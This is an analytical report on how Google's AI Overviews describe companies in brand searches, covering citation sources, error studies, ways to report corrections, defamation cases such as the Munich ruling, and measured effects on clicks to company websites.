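Wikipedia's lead partly reflects the choice of brands. A company valuable enough for Interbrand's ranking almost certainly has a long Wikipedia article, and if it is listed on a stock exchange, it also has a Yahoo Finance page. Many small companies have neither, so Google has to use other sources for them.

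The order is different for AI Overviews in general. *The 50 Most-Cited Websites in Google AI Overviews (November 2026)* (Ong, 2026) ranks websites by their share of the citations that go to the top 50 sites, using US searches on all topics. YouTube had 24.5%, Reddit 18.1% and Facebook 12.4%. The table gives shares of overviews, so the rankings can be compared but the percentages can't. Wikipedia comes first for famous brand names but isn't in the top three overall, while Reddit comes second overall but isn't among the five sites in the table. A likely reason is that a company's name on its own resembles a request for an encyclopedia entry, whereas many other searches are for advice or opinions.

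The old knowledge panel also relied heavily on Wikipedia for its description, so for many famous companies the main outside source of the text may have changed less than the layout.

### Competitors

Chris Long told Deda that competitors "can influence what AI says about your company". Ahrefs found few direct signs of this in its data. It obtained the full text of 58 overviews, and only two (3.4%) named a competitor. In the 57 lists of citations, it found one site that it could confirm belonged to a competitor.

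The 3.4% rate is uncertain because it comes from only 58 overviews. If they were a random sample, the 95% interval would run from about 1% to 12%. All 58 were also for very famous names searched on their own. A search for "Ikea alternatives" asks for competitors, so the result would probably name several.

The number of competitor-owned sites also depends on what counts as a competitor. Google owns YouTube and Microsoft owns LinkedIn, and both companies compete with others on Interbrand's list, such as Apple and Amazon. Ahrefs presumably treated the two sites as neutral platforms, since 22 of the lists included YouTube. A count of site owners would also miss a comparison article or video that a competitor paid someone else to publish. The data show that Google rarely mentions a rival when someone types only a famous name, but they can't rule out less visible influence.

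### The company's own pages

AI Overviews often cite a different page of a company's own site from the one Google ranks in the main column. In SE Ranking's data, homepages made up 71.1% of the links to brands' own sites in the organic top ten, but only 36.8% of the citations to those sites in AI Overviews. Product, service and category pages made up 22.9% of these citations, "About" and other company information pages 11.7%, and other pages the remaining 29% or so.

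Someone who wants the company's website needs the homepage, but that page may contain little more than pictures, slogans and current offers. A summary needs plain statements about what the company sells, when it started and who runs it, and these are more likely to be on the inner pages.

Deda also reports that 62.2% of the brand pages cited in overviews were not in the organic top ten for the same search. The share was 84.6% for "About" pages and 92.6% for product pages.

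Cited pages outside the top ten for a company's name may still rank well in other searches. SE Ranking compared the citations with the organic results for the name, but Google says it also runs related searches before it writes an overview. If one of those is about the company's products, a product page could rank first for it without reaching the top ten for the name.

Ahrefs' earlier study, *76% of AI Overview Citations Pull From the Top 10*, examined 1.9 million citations from a million overviews and found about three-quarters of them in the top ten search results. It covered citations to any site, for many kinds of searches, while SE Ranking's figure covers only a company's own pages in searches for its name. This difference may explain why the two results appear to contradict each other.

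Overviews have probably also gained citations since the earlier sample, which had about two per overview. *AI Citation drift*, a study that another tracking firm, SISTRIX, ran from December 2025 to April 2026, found an average of 11 different websites per overview. The top ten organic results can't supply 11 websites, so some citations must now come from lower results or other searches.

This makes a company's inner pages more important than their rank suggests. An "About" page that still names a former chief executive may get few visitors from searches for the company's name, but Google could use it in the summary those searchers see.

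### How much a company controls

In SE Ranking's study, 61% of citations came from platforms that brands "manage or take part in". Companies have much more control over some of these platforms than others.

| Type of source | Share of citations |
|---|---|
| The company's website | 33.8% |
| App store listings | 4.0% |
| Google Business Profile | 2.7% |
| Social and video platforms, mostly YouTube | 18.1% |
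| Review sites | 2.7% |

SE Ranking classes the website, app store listings and Business Profile as brand-managed, and together they make up 40.5%. The social, video and review sites, where a company can publish or respond, make up another 20.8%.

A company decides what its own YouTube videos say and can delete them. If a customer uploads a video about a broken product, the company can at most leave a comment, and the customer can switch comments off. The 18.1% figure doesn't separate companies' own posts from other people's.

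A company has even less control over a review. It can reply publicly and report a review that breaks the site's rules, but it can't change the customer's words or the score. Google's model may also process the reply, but the complaint stays on the page.

Even the brand-managed group contains other people's content. An app store listing shows users' ratings beside the developer's description, and a Business Profile includes customers' reviews. The website is the only source in the table that the company normally controls in full. Counting only websites, companies control about 34% of the citations. The 61% figure includes every source to which they can at least contribute.

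Other studies get different shares partly because they define control differently. *Google AI Overviews Decoded*, from Northwestern University's Spiegel Research Center, classed 47% of more than a thousand sources as "brand-controlled". The center ran 160 searches across four industries, and 43% of them produced an overview. Many of the searches were general questions rather than company names, so a brand-controlled page may have belonged to any company, including a rival of the one a reader had in mind.

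EMARKETER's *AI citations leave top search rankings behind as YouTube gains influence* reports a stricter estimate from an Ahrefs analysis of the thousand pages that ChatGPT cited most. Only 32.3% offered brands or publishers a chance to influence the answer. That share includes news articles, at 5.2%, which SE Ranking's 61% excludes. ChatGPT and Google also choose sources differently, so the gap between 32% and 61% is weak evidence about AI Overviews.

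Citation shares also don't measure how much of the text comes from each source. An overview may cite ten links for uncontroversial facts about a company's history and one complaint for the sentence that readers remember. According to Jonas Sickler, whom Schwartz quotes, the "Reputation" sections in brand overviews often highlight unfavourable material after a surge of bad press or customer complaints. Companies don't write the press coverage or the complaints, and Sickler noticed more of these sections in the weeks before December, so the share of citations that companies control may now be smaller than in SE Ranking's October figures.

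Schwartz remembers the early brand overviews as "overly positive" and wonders whether Google's models have become more confident about including criticism. A change in which pages Google retrieves could also make the overviews more critical, and his examples don't distinguish between the two explanations.

### How quickly the citations change

A list of citations from one day may be out of date the next. *How Stable Are AI Citations?* (Makosiewicz and Guan, 29 October 2026), an Ahrefs study, tracked about 37,500 citations daily for 20 days in five AI tools, including ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Google's AI search features. Between 50% and 83% of the citations were gone the next day, but about three-quarters of those came back within the 20 days.

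Citations that had lasted at least eight days came back after disappearing in 96–99% of cases, while 34–41% of those that had appeared for only one day never returned. So if Google has cited a page steadily and the citation suddenly disappears, the loss is usually temporary.

The 50–83% range covers all five tools, so it isn't specific to AI Overviews or to those about brands. SISTRIX found AI Overviews much steadier than AI Mode or ChatGPT. It checked the same searches once a week for 17 weeks. For 53% of the searches with AI Overviews, the list of cited websites never changed, and another 28% had isolated changes. In the remaining 19%, nearly half the cited websites each week were new.

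The two studies measured different things. SISTRIX counted websites, so it recorded no change if Google replaced one page on apple.com with another. It notes that turnover is higher when counting individual pages. Weekly checks also miss sources that disappear and return between checks, which the Ahrefs study suggests is common.

For brand searches, SISTRIX reports results only from AI Mode. The brand's own website appeared in all 17 weeks for 43% of these searches, and in at least 80% of the weeks for 66%. About 70% of the other sites changed every week. AI Overviews may also cite a company's own site more consistently than other sources. However, the two features usually cite different websites for the same search, so the AI Mode figures are only weak evidence about AI Overviews.

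### What a company learns from one check

The wording of an overview also changes, though not in step with the citations. Linehan's *AI Overviews Change Every 2 Days (But Never Change Their Mind)* covers more than 43,000 search phrases, each with at least 16 overviews recorded over a month in late 2025. The text differed between consecutive checks 70% of the time. On average, 45.5% of the cited pages were new, but the meaning stayed almost the same, with a similarity score of 0.95 out of 1.

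SISTRIX also found that in 87% of the searches whose cited websites never changed, Google still rewrote the text from week to week.

A citation beside a sentence doesn't prove that the sentence came from that page. If Google can replace nearly half the links and keep the same message, the message doesn't depend on any one of them. This fits Google's account that its models look for supporting pages while they write. Each version may also have come from the pages it cited, because many pages repeat the same facts about a company. Either way, if a company gets one cited page corrected, the error may remain in the overview with a different link beside it.

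The similarity score can also hide changes that matter to a company. It compares whole texts, so two summaries of Apple that differed only in the name of the chief executive would score close to 1. Linehan reports that, in overviews that named people, organisations or places, about 46% of the names changed from one version to the next. A company that checks once will probably see the usual gist, but it can't assume that other people see the same names, details or links. Ahrefs captured two overviews for "renters insurance" two minutes apart, and their opening paragraphs were different.

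Makosiewicz and Guan advise companies to count the days in the last seven on which an AI tool cited them. A company could also record the tool's wording over the same week to see whether an unwelcome sentence recurs or appeared only once. Makosiewicz and Guan also warn that one returning citation doesn't prove an edit worked. If a company rewrites its "About" page on Monday and Google cites it again on Tuesday, the citation may well have returned without the edit.

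## Errors, corrections and legal responsibility

No published study seems to have measured how often AI Overviews are wrong about companies. Tests on other subjects have found many errors, though the rates depend heavily on the questions and on how researchers graded the answers. A company can report a wrong overview to Google, but Google doesn't promise a reply. In May 2026 a court in Munich ordered Google to stop spreading false claims about two publishers and treated the overview as Google's own statement.

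### Error rates on other subjects

The most recent test, *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026), put 3,611 health questions to Google from 16 to 18 September 2026. Google showed an overview for 96.4% of them. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 graded the overviews using a marking scheme that physicians had written for each question. The overviews earned 54.2% of the accuracy points and 21.6% of the completeness points. For some questions the physicians had named a particular false or harmful claim to watch for, and 22.2% of the overviews on those questions contained it.

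The same researchers checked the citations with HallOumi, a program that compares a statement with the pages cited for it. They estimate that the pages supported 56.7% of the statements that had a citation. Of all statements, 20.8% were factual claims with no citation. Overviews that followed their sources closely were no more accurate than the others, so working links are a poor guide to whether an overview is right.

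Half of these questions were longer than 30 words, so they are very unlike a company's name. In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) used searches trending in the United States in March and April 2026, mostly about sport and entertainment. They split the overviews into 98,020 individual claims and used xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast model to compare each claim with the text of the cited pages. In a sample of 100 verdicts, human reviewers agreed with 98.

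The cited pages failed to support 11.0% of the claims. In 4.1% of cases, a cited page contradicted the claim or the pages disagreed with each other, and in 7.0% no page mentioned it. The average overview contained 13 claims, so between one and two of them lacked support. Some of those may still be true. The researchers also excluded citations to social platforms such as YouTube and Facebook, which may have been the source of a few claims that no page mentioned. This exclusion would probably affect more claims in searches for company names, because Google often cites such platforms for them.

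Neither figure for support is an ordinary error rate, but a test by the AI company Oumi for the New York Times came closer to one. It used SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions with known answers. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* reports that Oumi ran 4,326 searches and found that 85% of the overviews were correct with Gemini 2 and 91% with Gemini 3. However, the linked pages failed to confirm 56% of the correct Gemini 3 answers, up from 37% with Gemini 2.

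Google told The Deep View, in *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem* (2026), that the test had "serious holes". It said that SimpleQA contains wrong answers, that one AI was grading another, and that people don't search for such questions. The second objection has some support. Agnoli and colleagues compared HallOumi, the program Oumi used, with human coders on 100 statements. The program and the coders disagreed on 19, and in 16 of those the coders found support that HallOumi had missed, so Oumi's 56% is probably too high. The third objection applies just as well to company names, which none of these studies tested as a group. All three studies also predate Google's move to a Gemini 4 model in November.

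*The Popular Get More Popular* (2026) found that AI search engines mention the most popular fifth of brands far more often than the least popular. *Per-Entity Bias Mapping for AI Visibility* (2026) put 1,400 queries about 100 entities to two AI platforms and checked whether the references in the answers existed. About 38% of the references were invented in answers to factual questions, and 57% in answers to questions about regulatory compliance. Neither result shows how often AI descriptions of companies are wrong.

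### Reporting a mistake

Google calls the people and organisations in its knowledge panels "self-authoritative", meaning they are a good source of facts about themselves. To suggest changes, a company's representative first has to claim the panel. They search for the company, click "Claim this knowledge panel" at the bottom, and sign in to one of the company's official accounts. Google lists YouTube, Facebook, Twitter and Search Console, its tool for site owners. Some panels don't have the button.

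The representative can then search for the company again, click "Suggest edits" and explain what is wrong with each fact. Google's *Submit feedback on content about you* asks for links to public pages that support the change, and Google compares the suggestion with other information on the web before it decides.

Anyone can report an AI Overview by clicking the thumbs-down icon below it, choosing "Report a problem" and picking a category. They can add details in a text box. Google receives the search and its results along with the report.

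| | Knowledge panel | AI Overview |
|---|---|---|
| Who can report a mistake | Anyone, but Google can give verified representatives priority | Anyone, with no way to verify a company |
| What they send | A correction for each fact, with supporting links | A category of problem and optional details |
| Google's reply | An email, usually within a few days for verified representatives | None promised |
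| What happens to the report | An accepted change goes into the Knowledge Graph | Google uses it to improve AI Overviews in general |

The main difference (last row) is that an accepted correction changes the stored fact, but a sentence in an overview may have no stored entry to correct.

A company couldn't edit the description in the old panel either. Google tells companies to ask the source, often Wikipedia, for a correction, and correcting the source usually changes the panel as well. If the source refuses and the company has strong evidence, Google may remove the description, but it won't write a new one. Correcting the source is less reliable for an overview because the citations change so often.

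It is not known whether the claim and edit functions are still available in the new right-hand panel. Google's instructions describe the old panel, and Rijo found no help-page update when the layout changed. The rows of facts may still come from the Knowledge Graph. If so, an accepted edit could correct a founder's name there, even if it didn't change the prose above. A company that has already claimed its panel can check whether the functions remain by signing in with the verified account and searching for its name.

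### Controls for website owners

Google offers websites several settings to limit what it takes from their pages. "Nosnippet" blocks any extract from a page, "max-snippet" caps the extract's length, and "data-nosnippet" excludes only marked parts of the page. "Noindex" keeps the page out of search altogether. These settings also affect ordinary results, so a company that uses them to limit AI Overviews makes its own links less informative or loses them.

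In June 2026 Google began testing a separate control in Search Console. PPC Land's *Google reacts to UK order with a Search Console AI opt-out toggle* (2026) reports that it launched on 3 June, the day the UK's Competition and Markets Authority imposed a binding requirement on Google. PPC Land's *Google gives site owners a toggle to exit AI Overviews* explains that sites are included by default. If an owner opts out, Google stops linking to the site in its AI search features and stops using its pages to write the answers. Google later rolled the control out globally, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Global* (2026).

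Sites that opt out stay in the ordinary results, as 9to5Google's *Google will let websites opt-out of AI Mode & Overviews in Search* notes, but the setting doesn't cover the Gemini app. It is also separate from Google-Extended, an older control that some owners may have mistaken for an opt-out. Search Engine Journal points out that Google-Extended never determined whether a page could appear in an AI Overview.

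None of these settings stops Google from describing a company. A company can apply them only to its own pages, and it doesn't own most of the pages that Google cites about it. If it opts out, Google can still write the overview from pages that other people own.

Opting out could easily make a bad overview worse, because without the company's own pages the model has to rely on what other people have written. Opting out makes more sense for a newspaper, which loses readers when Google summarises its articles, than for a manufacturer that wants Google to describe its product range correctly.

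### Wolf River Electric

Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor in Minnesota, sued Google in a state court in March 2025. According to PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims*, the contractor's sales staff had noticed cancelled contracts late in 2024. No government had ever sued the company, but former customers said they had backed out after reading in Google search results that it had settled a lawsuit with the state's attorney general over deceptive sales practices.

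Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age* quotes slightly different wording, which describes the company as "currently facing a lawsuit from the Minnesota Attorney General". The two versions may come from separate searches, because the wording of overviews often changes. These changes could matter in court, where a company has to show what its customers saw.

Wolf River put its 2024 losses at $24.7 million in a letter to Google, and TechHelp.ca's *A court just ruled Google liable for false AI claims* reports that the company is seeking between $110 million and $210 million. The case is unusually concrete because Wolf River can point to cancelled contracts, while few companies can find out why a customer left.

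The central question is whether Google is legally responsible for a false sentence its model wrote. US law generally protects websites from liability for content other people provide. That protection covers a search result that links to someone else's article, but it is much less clear whether it covers a claim no one else made.

No court has answered that question in this case. The parties have spent much of the time arguing over which court should hear it. Google moved the case to federal court, which companies often prefer, but in January 2026 Judge Jeffrey Bryan found that it had done so too late (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026). Google had already learned from the $24.7 million letter that the case was large enough to move. Bryan sent the case back to state court (Mealey's, *Google's Removal Of AI Defamation Case Untimely, Judge Says*, 2026). No later ruling seems to have been reported,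 and Wolf River's allegations remain unproven.

### Lawsuits by individuals

People have also sued over AI Overviews. The Canadian musician Ashley MacIsaac filed a $1.5 million claim in Ontario in February 2026. He says an overview confused him with another man of the same surname and falsely reported convictions for sexual offences. He learned of it when a First Nation cancelled one of his concerts. In Illinois, a man sued over an overview that allegedly described him as serving a life sentence for several murders. Google's request to dismiss that case was still pending in November 2025, according to Mealey's *Parties Brief Court On AI Overview Murder Defamation Case Issues* (2025).

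On 24 July 2026, Delaware judge Meghan Adams refused to dismiss a related lawsuit against Google, calling the dispute "a new frontier for defamation law" (Claims Journal, 2026). The activist Robby Starbuck says that Bard, Google's earlier chatbot, produced false accusations of sexual assault, among other claims. The decision means that such a claim can survive an early challenge in one US state, but it doesn't establish that Google is liable. A chatbot's answer also differs from an overview because no search results surround it.

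### The Munich ruling

The clearest decision so far came on 28 May 2026, when the Munich I Regional Court in Germany ruled in favour of two related publishing companies (LG München I, 2026). In January, someone had searched for a company name together with "Betrugsmasche" (German for "scam"), a word Google's autocomplete suggested when a user typed the name. The overview answered yes and described the business as known for dubious practices.

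According to the overview, the publishers lured customers into subscriptions, billed them after phone calls that never took place and kept changing their names. It also included advice for victims. The first source it cited was a law firm's warning about a different company and didn't mention the publishers.

The publishers' lawyers complained by letter and email on 2 February. Google replied the same day that it couldn't handle complaints at that email address and directed them to an online form, which they then used. A search on 10 February still produced much the same text. On 24 February Google asked for more information. Later overviews distinguished the publishers from the dubious firm and included a warning not to confuse the two.

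Google argued that it was only running a search engine, which automatically displays other people's information. German courts require a search engine to act only once someone has pointed out an obvious violation of the law, and Google said the complaints had not pointed one out. It added that users could see the links and knew they had to check AI answers, and that there was no risk of a repeat because the text had since disappeared.

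The court disagreed because the overview had summarised the results in its own words, arranged them under its own headings and, above all, included claims that appeared on none of the linked pages. The court treated those claims as Google's because Google provides the AI and controls how it works. It also noted that Google could have compared the overview with its sources without contacting anyone, but hadn't done so even after the complaints.

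The links didn't help Google's defence either, because the overview made complete sense without them and readers had little reason to click. The court compared this with newspaper headlines, for which a publisher can be liable even if the article corrects the impression. It added that the feature would be much less useful if people had to check every link.

The order bans Google from repeating eight kinds of claim about the larger publisher, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. The court rejected some of the bans the publishers requested and left open whether Google has to check an overview before anyone complains. The publishers had applied for a preliminary injunction, so damages were not at issue. Google told Xpert.Digital, in *When AI commits character assassination* (2026), that the case concerned "specific and narrowly defined errors" and that it planned to appeal. No appeal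 decision seems to have been reported.

The search in this case included the word "scam". But the "Reputation" sections that observers noticed in brand overviews this autumn can show complaints even when someone searches only for the brand name, so a mix-up like the one in Munich could reach people who weren't looking for complaints.

### Whose statement it is

A knowledge panel mostly repeats what other people have written. If it shows a false sentence from Wikipedia, the company it describes can raise the error with Wikipedia's editors. An overview, however, can contain a false sentence that isn't on any website. In the Munich court's view, the company can't sue the cited sites in that case, because they never made the claim, and it might have no one to hold responsible if Google had to act only on obvious violations.

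Xu and colleagues' results suggest that this isn't an isolated case. In their sample, 7.0% of claims appeared on none of the cited pages that they could read. Most were probably harmless, such as a true detail with the wrong link. But the Munich court was most willing to treat harmful claims of this kind as Google's own.

The new right-hand panel makes it harder to distinguish stored facts from newly written sentences, since both appear under the label "AI Overview". A court could assess the panel line by line, treating the founders' names as repeated data and the prose as Google's statement, or it could treat the whole panel as Google's statement. Under German law, the question is how a reasonable user would understand the page, and a user who sees one label has little reason to think that the facts and the prose come from different sources. No court appears to have considered the new layout.

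### Who should describe a company

Schwartz thought the right-hand column was a better place for these overviews than the main results, but he was uneasy about trusting AI to write about a brand as well as the company would on its own website. The company knows its products, has a reason to keep the facts current and can correct a mistake the same day.

A company also has a reason to leave damaging information off its own website. In the Munich case, Google submitted reviews in which customers complained that they had paid for subscriptions they never received and that the publisher always gave the same standard reply. Someone about to subscribe would want to know about such complaints, but wouldn't expect to find them on the publisher's website. The court noted that under German law companies usually have to put up with true statements of fact, even damaging ones, but not with false ones.

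The case for independent sources is good, but it supports the old knowledge panel at least as well as the new overview. Companies didn't write the panel's description either, and readers could see its source. The law firm's warning in Munich was also independent of the publishers, but it was about someone else.

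## Effects on visits to company websites

Nobody seems to have measured whether the move to the right-hand column sends more or fewer people to companies' websites. The best related evidence is a randomised experiment from early 2026, in which overviews at the top of the main column cut clicks on websites by almost half, while overviews lower down made no measurable difference. The move may therefore have increased visits to companies whose overviews used to sit above their own links, but it probably brought back few visits for those whose overviews sat halfway down the page.

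### What observers expect

When McSweeney reported the new layout, he said, "Assuming it is a change, it's a good one." Schwartz also preferred it. Neither gave traffic figures, so these are opinions about how the page looks with the company's own site first and the AI text to the side.

Chris Long told Deda he worries that people now get an impression of a company from Google's AI before they visit its website, and that negative reviews can be part of that impression. He was talking about brand overviews in general, before the first reports of the move to the right-hand column, but his worry also applies to overviews in that position.

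Long and the other two could all be right. A company might get more visits because its link is easier to find, and still lose a customer who reads about a complaint in the panel. People who click also arrive with Google's description in mind, which click counts don't measure.

### An experiment with hidden overviews

For *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, Agarwal and Sen (2026) recruited 1,065 desktop Chrome users in the United States. Each kept a browser extension installed for two weeks in January and February 2026. For 374 of them, chosen at random, the extension removed every AI Overview and moved the other results up. Another 396 saw Google's normal page, and the rest got AI Mode instead. In the first two groups, more than 95% noticed no change or weren't sure.

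When Google produced an overview, people who saw it clicked through to outside websites 0.38 times per search. People whose browser extension hid it did so 0.61 times, so the overviews cut these clicks by 38%. With the overview, 72% of searches led to no such click, compared with 54% without it. The overviews didn't measurably change clicks on ads or the number of searches people made.

In a later summary of their revised results, Agarwal and Sen put the reduction at 39.8%. Links inside the overviews received only about 8% of all clicks. Google has said that overviews send websites better visitors, but Agarwal and Sen found no sign of this in their revised paper. People stayed about as long on the sites they visited, and left immediately about as often, whether or not they had seen overviews.

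Because chance decided who saw the overviews, the experiment compares like with like. The April version of the paper also split the results by where the overview appeared:

| Position of the overview | Clicks per search, overview shown | Clicks per search, overview hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Top of the main column | 0.32 | 0.60 |
| Lower down | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| No overview for this search | 0.63 | 0.66 |

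The last row is a check. The extension had nothing to hide on those searches, and the two groups behaved almost alike.

More than 80% of the overviews were at the top, where they cut clicks by about 47%. The first organic result lost the most clicks, getting 0.12 per search when an overview was above it and 0.23 when the extension hid the overview. On a search for a company's name, that result is normally the company's own site.

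The finding about lower overviews is less certain because Google, not the researchers, chose the positions. Even with the overviews hidden, people clicked more often on pages where the overview would have been lower down. Google may put overviews lower on searches where people want a website anyway, in which case an overview might reduce clicks only slightly wherever it appeared.

Ahrefs and Schwartz disagree about where most brand overviews appeared before the move, so it is unclear how many companies had the kind that reduces clicks to websites.

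The experiment doesn't show how a panel in the right-hand column affects visits to company websites. The panel is beside the first result and visible without scrolling, so the AI text is now more prominent for companies whose overview used to be halfway down the page, where people usually had to scroll to see it. However, the old knowledge panel was in the same place and also answered simple questions, so the effect depends on whether people click less with the new panel than they did with the old one.

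### Studies without random assignment

Other studies compare searches that had an overview with searches that didn't. But Google decides which searches get an overview, and people might click less on those searches even without one.

Researchers at the Pew Research Center recorded the browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb et al., 2026) reports that people clicked on a search result in 8% of visits to pages with an overview and 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked on a source cited in the overview in only 1% of visits. They ended their browsing session after 26% of visits to pages with an overview and 16% of visits to pages without one.

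The researchers used a statistical model to adjust for the length and grammar of each search and for each person's habits, and the odds of a click were still about half as high when there was an overview. But the model didn't account for whether someone wanted a particular website. Searches of that kind rarely had overviews in 2025 and often end in a click, so they probably raised the 15% figure and made the overviews look more harmful than they were. The researchers also collected the results pages in April, up to six weeks after the searches, so some overviews may have appeared or disappeared in the meantime.

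Ahrefs' *New Research* (2026) puts the reduction in click-through rate higher, at 58% for the page ranked first. Ahrefs took 150,000 search phrases with overviews and 150,000 informational phrases without them. It compared their average desktop click-through rates in December 2023, before AI Overviews launched, with those in December 2025. Pages in second place lost about half their clicks, and pages in tenth place lost nearly 20%.

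The phrases without overviews show how click-through rates changed for other reasons, so this comparison is much fairer than a simple before-and-after one. The two groups may still differ, though. If Google shows overviews mainly for questions with short answers, anything else that made such answers easier to find on the results page would have affected that group most, and Ahrefs would have counted the effect as part of the 58%.

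Ahrefs' announcement adds that Google now keeps 58 of every 100 clicks that once went to top-ranking websites. This overstates the finding, because the estimate applies only to searches with an overview. The estimate is also closer to the experiment's results than the experiment's 38% figure suggests, since that figure covers clicks to all outside websites. For the first organic result below an overview at the top of the page, the experiment found a loss of about 48%.

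The marketing agency Seer Interactive followed 5.47 million search phrases for 53 companies whose websites it tracks, from January 2025 to February 2026. According to its *AIO Impact on Google CTR* (2026), the organic click-through rate on phrases with AI Overviews fell from 3.2% to 1.3% by December 2025, then recovered to 2.4% in February. On phrases without overviews, it rose from 2.8% to 3.8% over the 14 months. These figures cover all sorts of searches and don't separate out searches for the companies' names.

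Seer used the same phrases every month, so a change in the mix of phrases can't explain the trend. A bigger problem is that Seer checked each phrase's latest results page for an overview and applied the answer to every earlier month. A phrase that got its first overview in 2026 therefore counts as having had one since January 2025. This may be why the group with overviews started with the higher click-through rate.

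Seer suspects the rate rose on the other phrases because overviews began appearing on the searches where people were least likely to click. But phrases couldn't leave the group once Seer had fixed the labels, so it is hard to see how this would have raised the group's rate.

Seer also compared informational searches by whether the overview cited the company's site:

- No overview: about 33,500 clicks per million impressions (an impression is one showing of a link).
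- An overview that cited the site: about 20,700.
- An overview that didn't cite the site: about 9,400.

A citation may bring some of these extra clicks, but a well-known site is also likely to attract both citations and clicks.

In August, Search Engine Land published another study, *What 9 months of AI Overview data and 51,000+ tracked events reveal* (Galinos, 2026), which describes swings in traffic and gaps in attribution (working out where a visit came from). A count of events can't by itself show how many visits a site would have had without overviews. The study also came out before overviews became common on brand searches in September.

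### People who type a company's name

Most of these results concern people looking for information. Someone who asks how to descale a kettle may need nothing more than the overview, but someone who types "Ikea" to buy a bookcase online still has to go to Ikea's website.

Suppose that 80 of every 100 people who search for a company's name want its website and click on it whatever else is on the page. The other 20 want to know something about the company and would visit the site if there were no overview. If the overview keeps half of those 20 on Google, the site loses 10% of its visits. That is far below the 38% or 58% in the studies, even though the overview stops half of the people it could influence from visiting.

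The studies' dates are another reason for caution. Overviews were still rare on navigational searches in late 2025, so the earlier click studies can't have included many of them. Search Engine Journal's *Google AI Overviews Study Finds Lost Clicks Weren't Lower Quality* reports that Agarwal and Sen's revised paper adds an analysis by type of search. But the paper's data are from January and February 2026, months before Google began showing overviews for most well-known names.

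Van Buskirk analysed 846,000 Google sessions for *AI Overviews Disrupt Navigational Search* and found that when an overview appeared, people spent more time reading on the results page instead of clicking through. This supports Long's view that even people who type a brand name will read what Google has written about it.

Longer time on the results page is weaker evidence of lost visits, because people may still click a result in the end. Google also chose which brand searches got an overview, and it may have favoured names with several meanings or companies that people wanted to check. People would probably have taken longer over those searches anyway.

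The counts of brand overviews from the end of September also don't measure the effect on visits to company websites. Search Engine Journal notes that Ahrefs didn't report clicks for the famous brands it checked.

### What site owners can see

For most of the history of AI Overviews, a company couldn't tell whether a visitor had come from one. Ahrefs' *How to Track AI Overviews* (2026) explains that such a visit appeared in a site's statistics either as ordinary Google search traffic or with no source.

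Google launched separate AI reports in Search Console on 3 June 2026, at first showing only impressions. In August, Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Console Generative AI Performance Report Expands To More* (2026) found that they still had no data on clicks or on what people had searched for.

Schwartz (2026) reported in *New Google Search Console Generative AI Click, Query & Impression Share Data* that on 1 December Google began adding clicks and click-through rates for its AI search features, including AI Overviews and AI Mode, to Search Console. For privacy reasons, Google sorts searches into topics called query groups instead of showing them individually. Southern (2026), in *Google Search Console Now Shows Clicks From AI Overviews & AI Mode*, wrote that day that query groups were still to come.

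Google's *Generative AI performance report (Search)*, a help page from before the December change, lists breakdowns by page, country, date and device, but none by AI feature or column. Apple could therefore see how many desktop clicks its homepage received from Google's AI features, but not how many came from the panel beside the results for "apple".

Google says that half the sites with daily impressions in its AI features have a higher click-through rate there than in Search overall. Two quick checks found a less favourable picture:

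- In ten sites that Southern (2026), in *Google AI CTR Was Less Than Half Of Web CTR*, examined, the combined rate for AI features was less than half the rate for web search.
- Wilson-Beales (2026), in *Google has revealed its AI click data. Here's what I found*, found that Google's statement didn't hold for most of the sites he checked, though he warned that they weren't a fair sample.

These checks don't disprove Google's statement, because Google counted every site equally, whereas a combined rate depends mainly on the sites with the most impressions. By Google's account, the other half of sites don't have a higher rate in AI features.

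Neither comparison is a good measure of the effect of overviews. A site's overall click-through rate includes people who typed its name and clicked straight through, which can make the rate for AI features look poor. Wilson-Beales also points out that the reports can't show how much traffic AI has displaced. Someone who reads the panel and leaves adds an impression without a click, but might not have visited the site under the old layout either.

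Average position is also a poor guide. Taylor (2026) explains in *Google's 'Generative AI' Search Console Data Is A Trap For Marketers* that Search Console counts every link in an overview as position one. A site's average can therefore improve because Google cites it more often, even if its organic rankings haven't changed.

The ordinary performance report is more useful here. It lists many individual searches, and its totals still include the AI features, according to Google's *Introducing Search Generative AI performance reports in Search Console* (2026). A company can use it to look up all the clicks its site received from desktop searches for its exact name. Search Console can also separate branded from non-branded traffic, but Google's *Insights report* warns that AI sorts the searches and may mislabel some. Filtering by hand for the exact name is safer when studying searches for the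 brand name alone.

### A comparison with invented numbers

An agency that works for many companies could use these figures to estimate the effect of the move by comparing brand names whose layout changed with those whose layout stayed the same. All the numbers in this example are invented.

Suppose the agency manages 40 brand names and saves each one's desktop results page every day. Around 22 October, the overviews for 25 of the names move to the right-hand column. The other 15 stay in the main column until mid-November. For each group, the agency adds up the impressions and clicks from searches for the names alone, in the three weeks before the move and the three weeks after. It counts every click to the company's site, because some people may now use the button in the panel instead of the organic link.

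| Invented data | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 names whose layout changed | 52,000 clicks from 100,000 impressions (52%) | 59,400 clicks from 110,000 impressions (54%) | +2 points |
| 15 names whose layout stayed the same | 30,000 clicks from 60,000 impressions (50%) | 31,800 clicks from 60,000 impressions (53%) | +3 points |

If the agency looked only at the first row, it would conclude that the new layout had helped. But the click-through rate rose even more for the names that kept the old layout, so something else must have raised it, perhaps the start of the Christmas shopping season. The estimated effect of the move is the first change minus the second:

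2 − 3 = −1 percentage point

The first group's expected rate without the move was 55%, or 60,500 clicks. The group got 59,400, so the move reduced visits to these companies' websites by about 1,100 in three weeks.

This is correct only if both groups would have changed by the same amount without the move. The agency can partly test this by checking whether the two groups' rates rose and fell together in earlier weeks. It should also compare similar companies, since late November brings many more shoppers to a clothing brand than to a maker of accounting software. With only 15 names in the second group, one company's television campaign could produce the whole difference, so the agency should repeat the calculation leaving out each name in turn.

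A before-and-after comparison of visits can't start much earlier than October, because many brand names got their first overview in the last days of September. Starting in August would mix the effect of the overview's arrival with the effect of its later move. Names that kept the old layout may also be hard to find, since Schwartz wrote in December that brand overviews almost always appear on the right. An agency that didn't save copies of its results pages in October may not be able to tell which names changed, or when.

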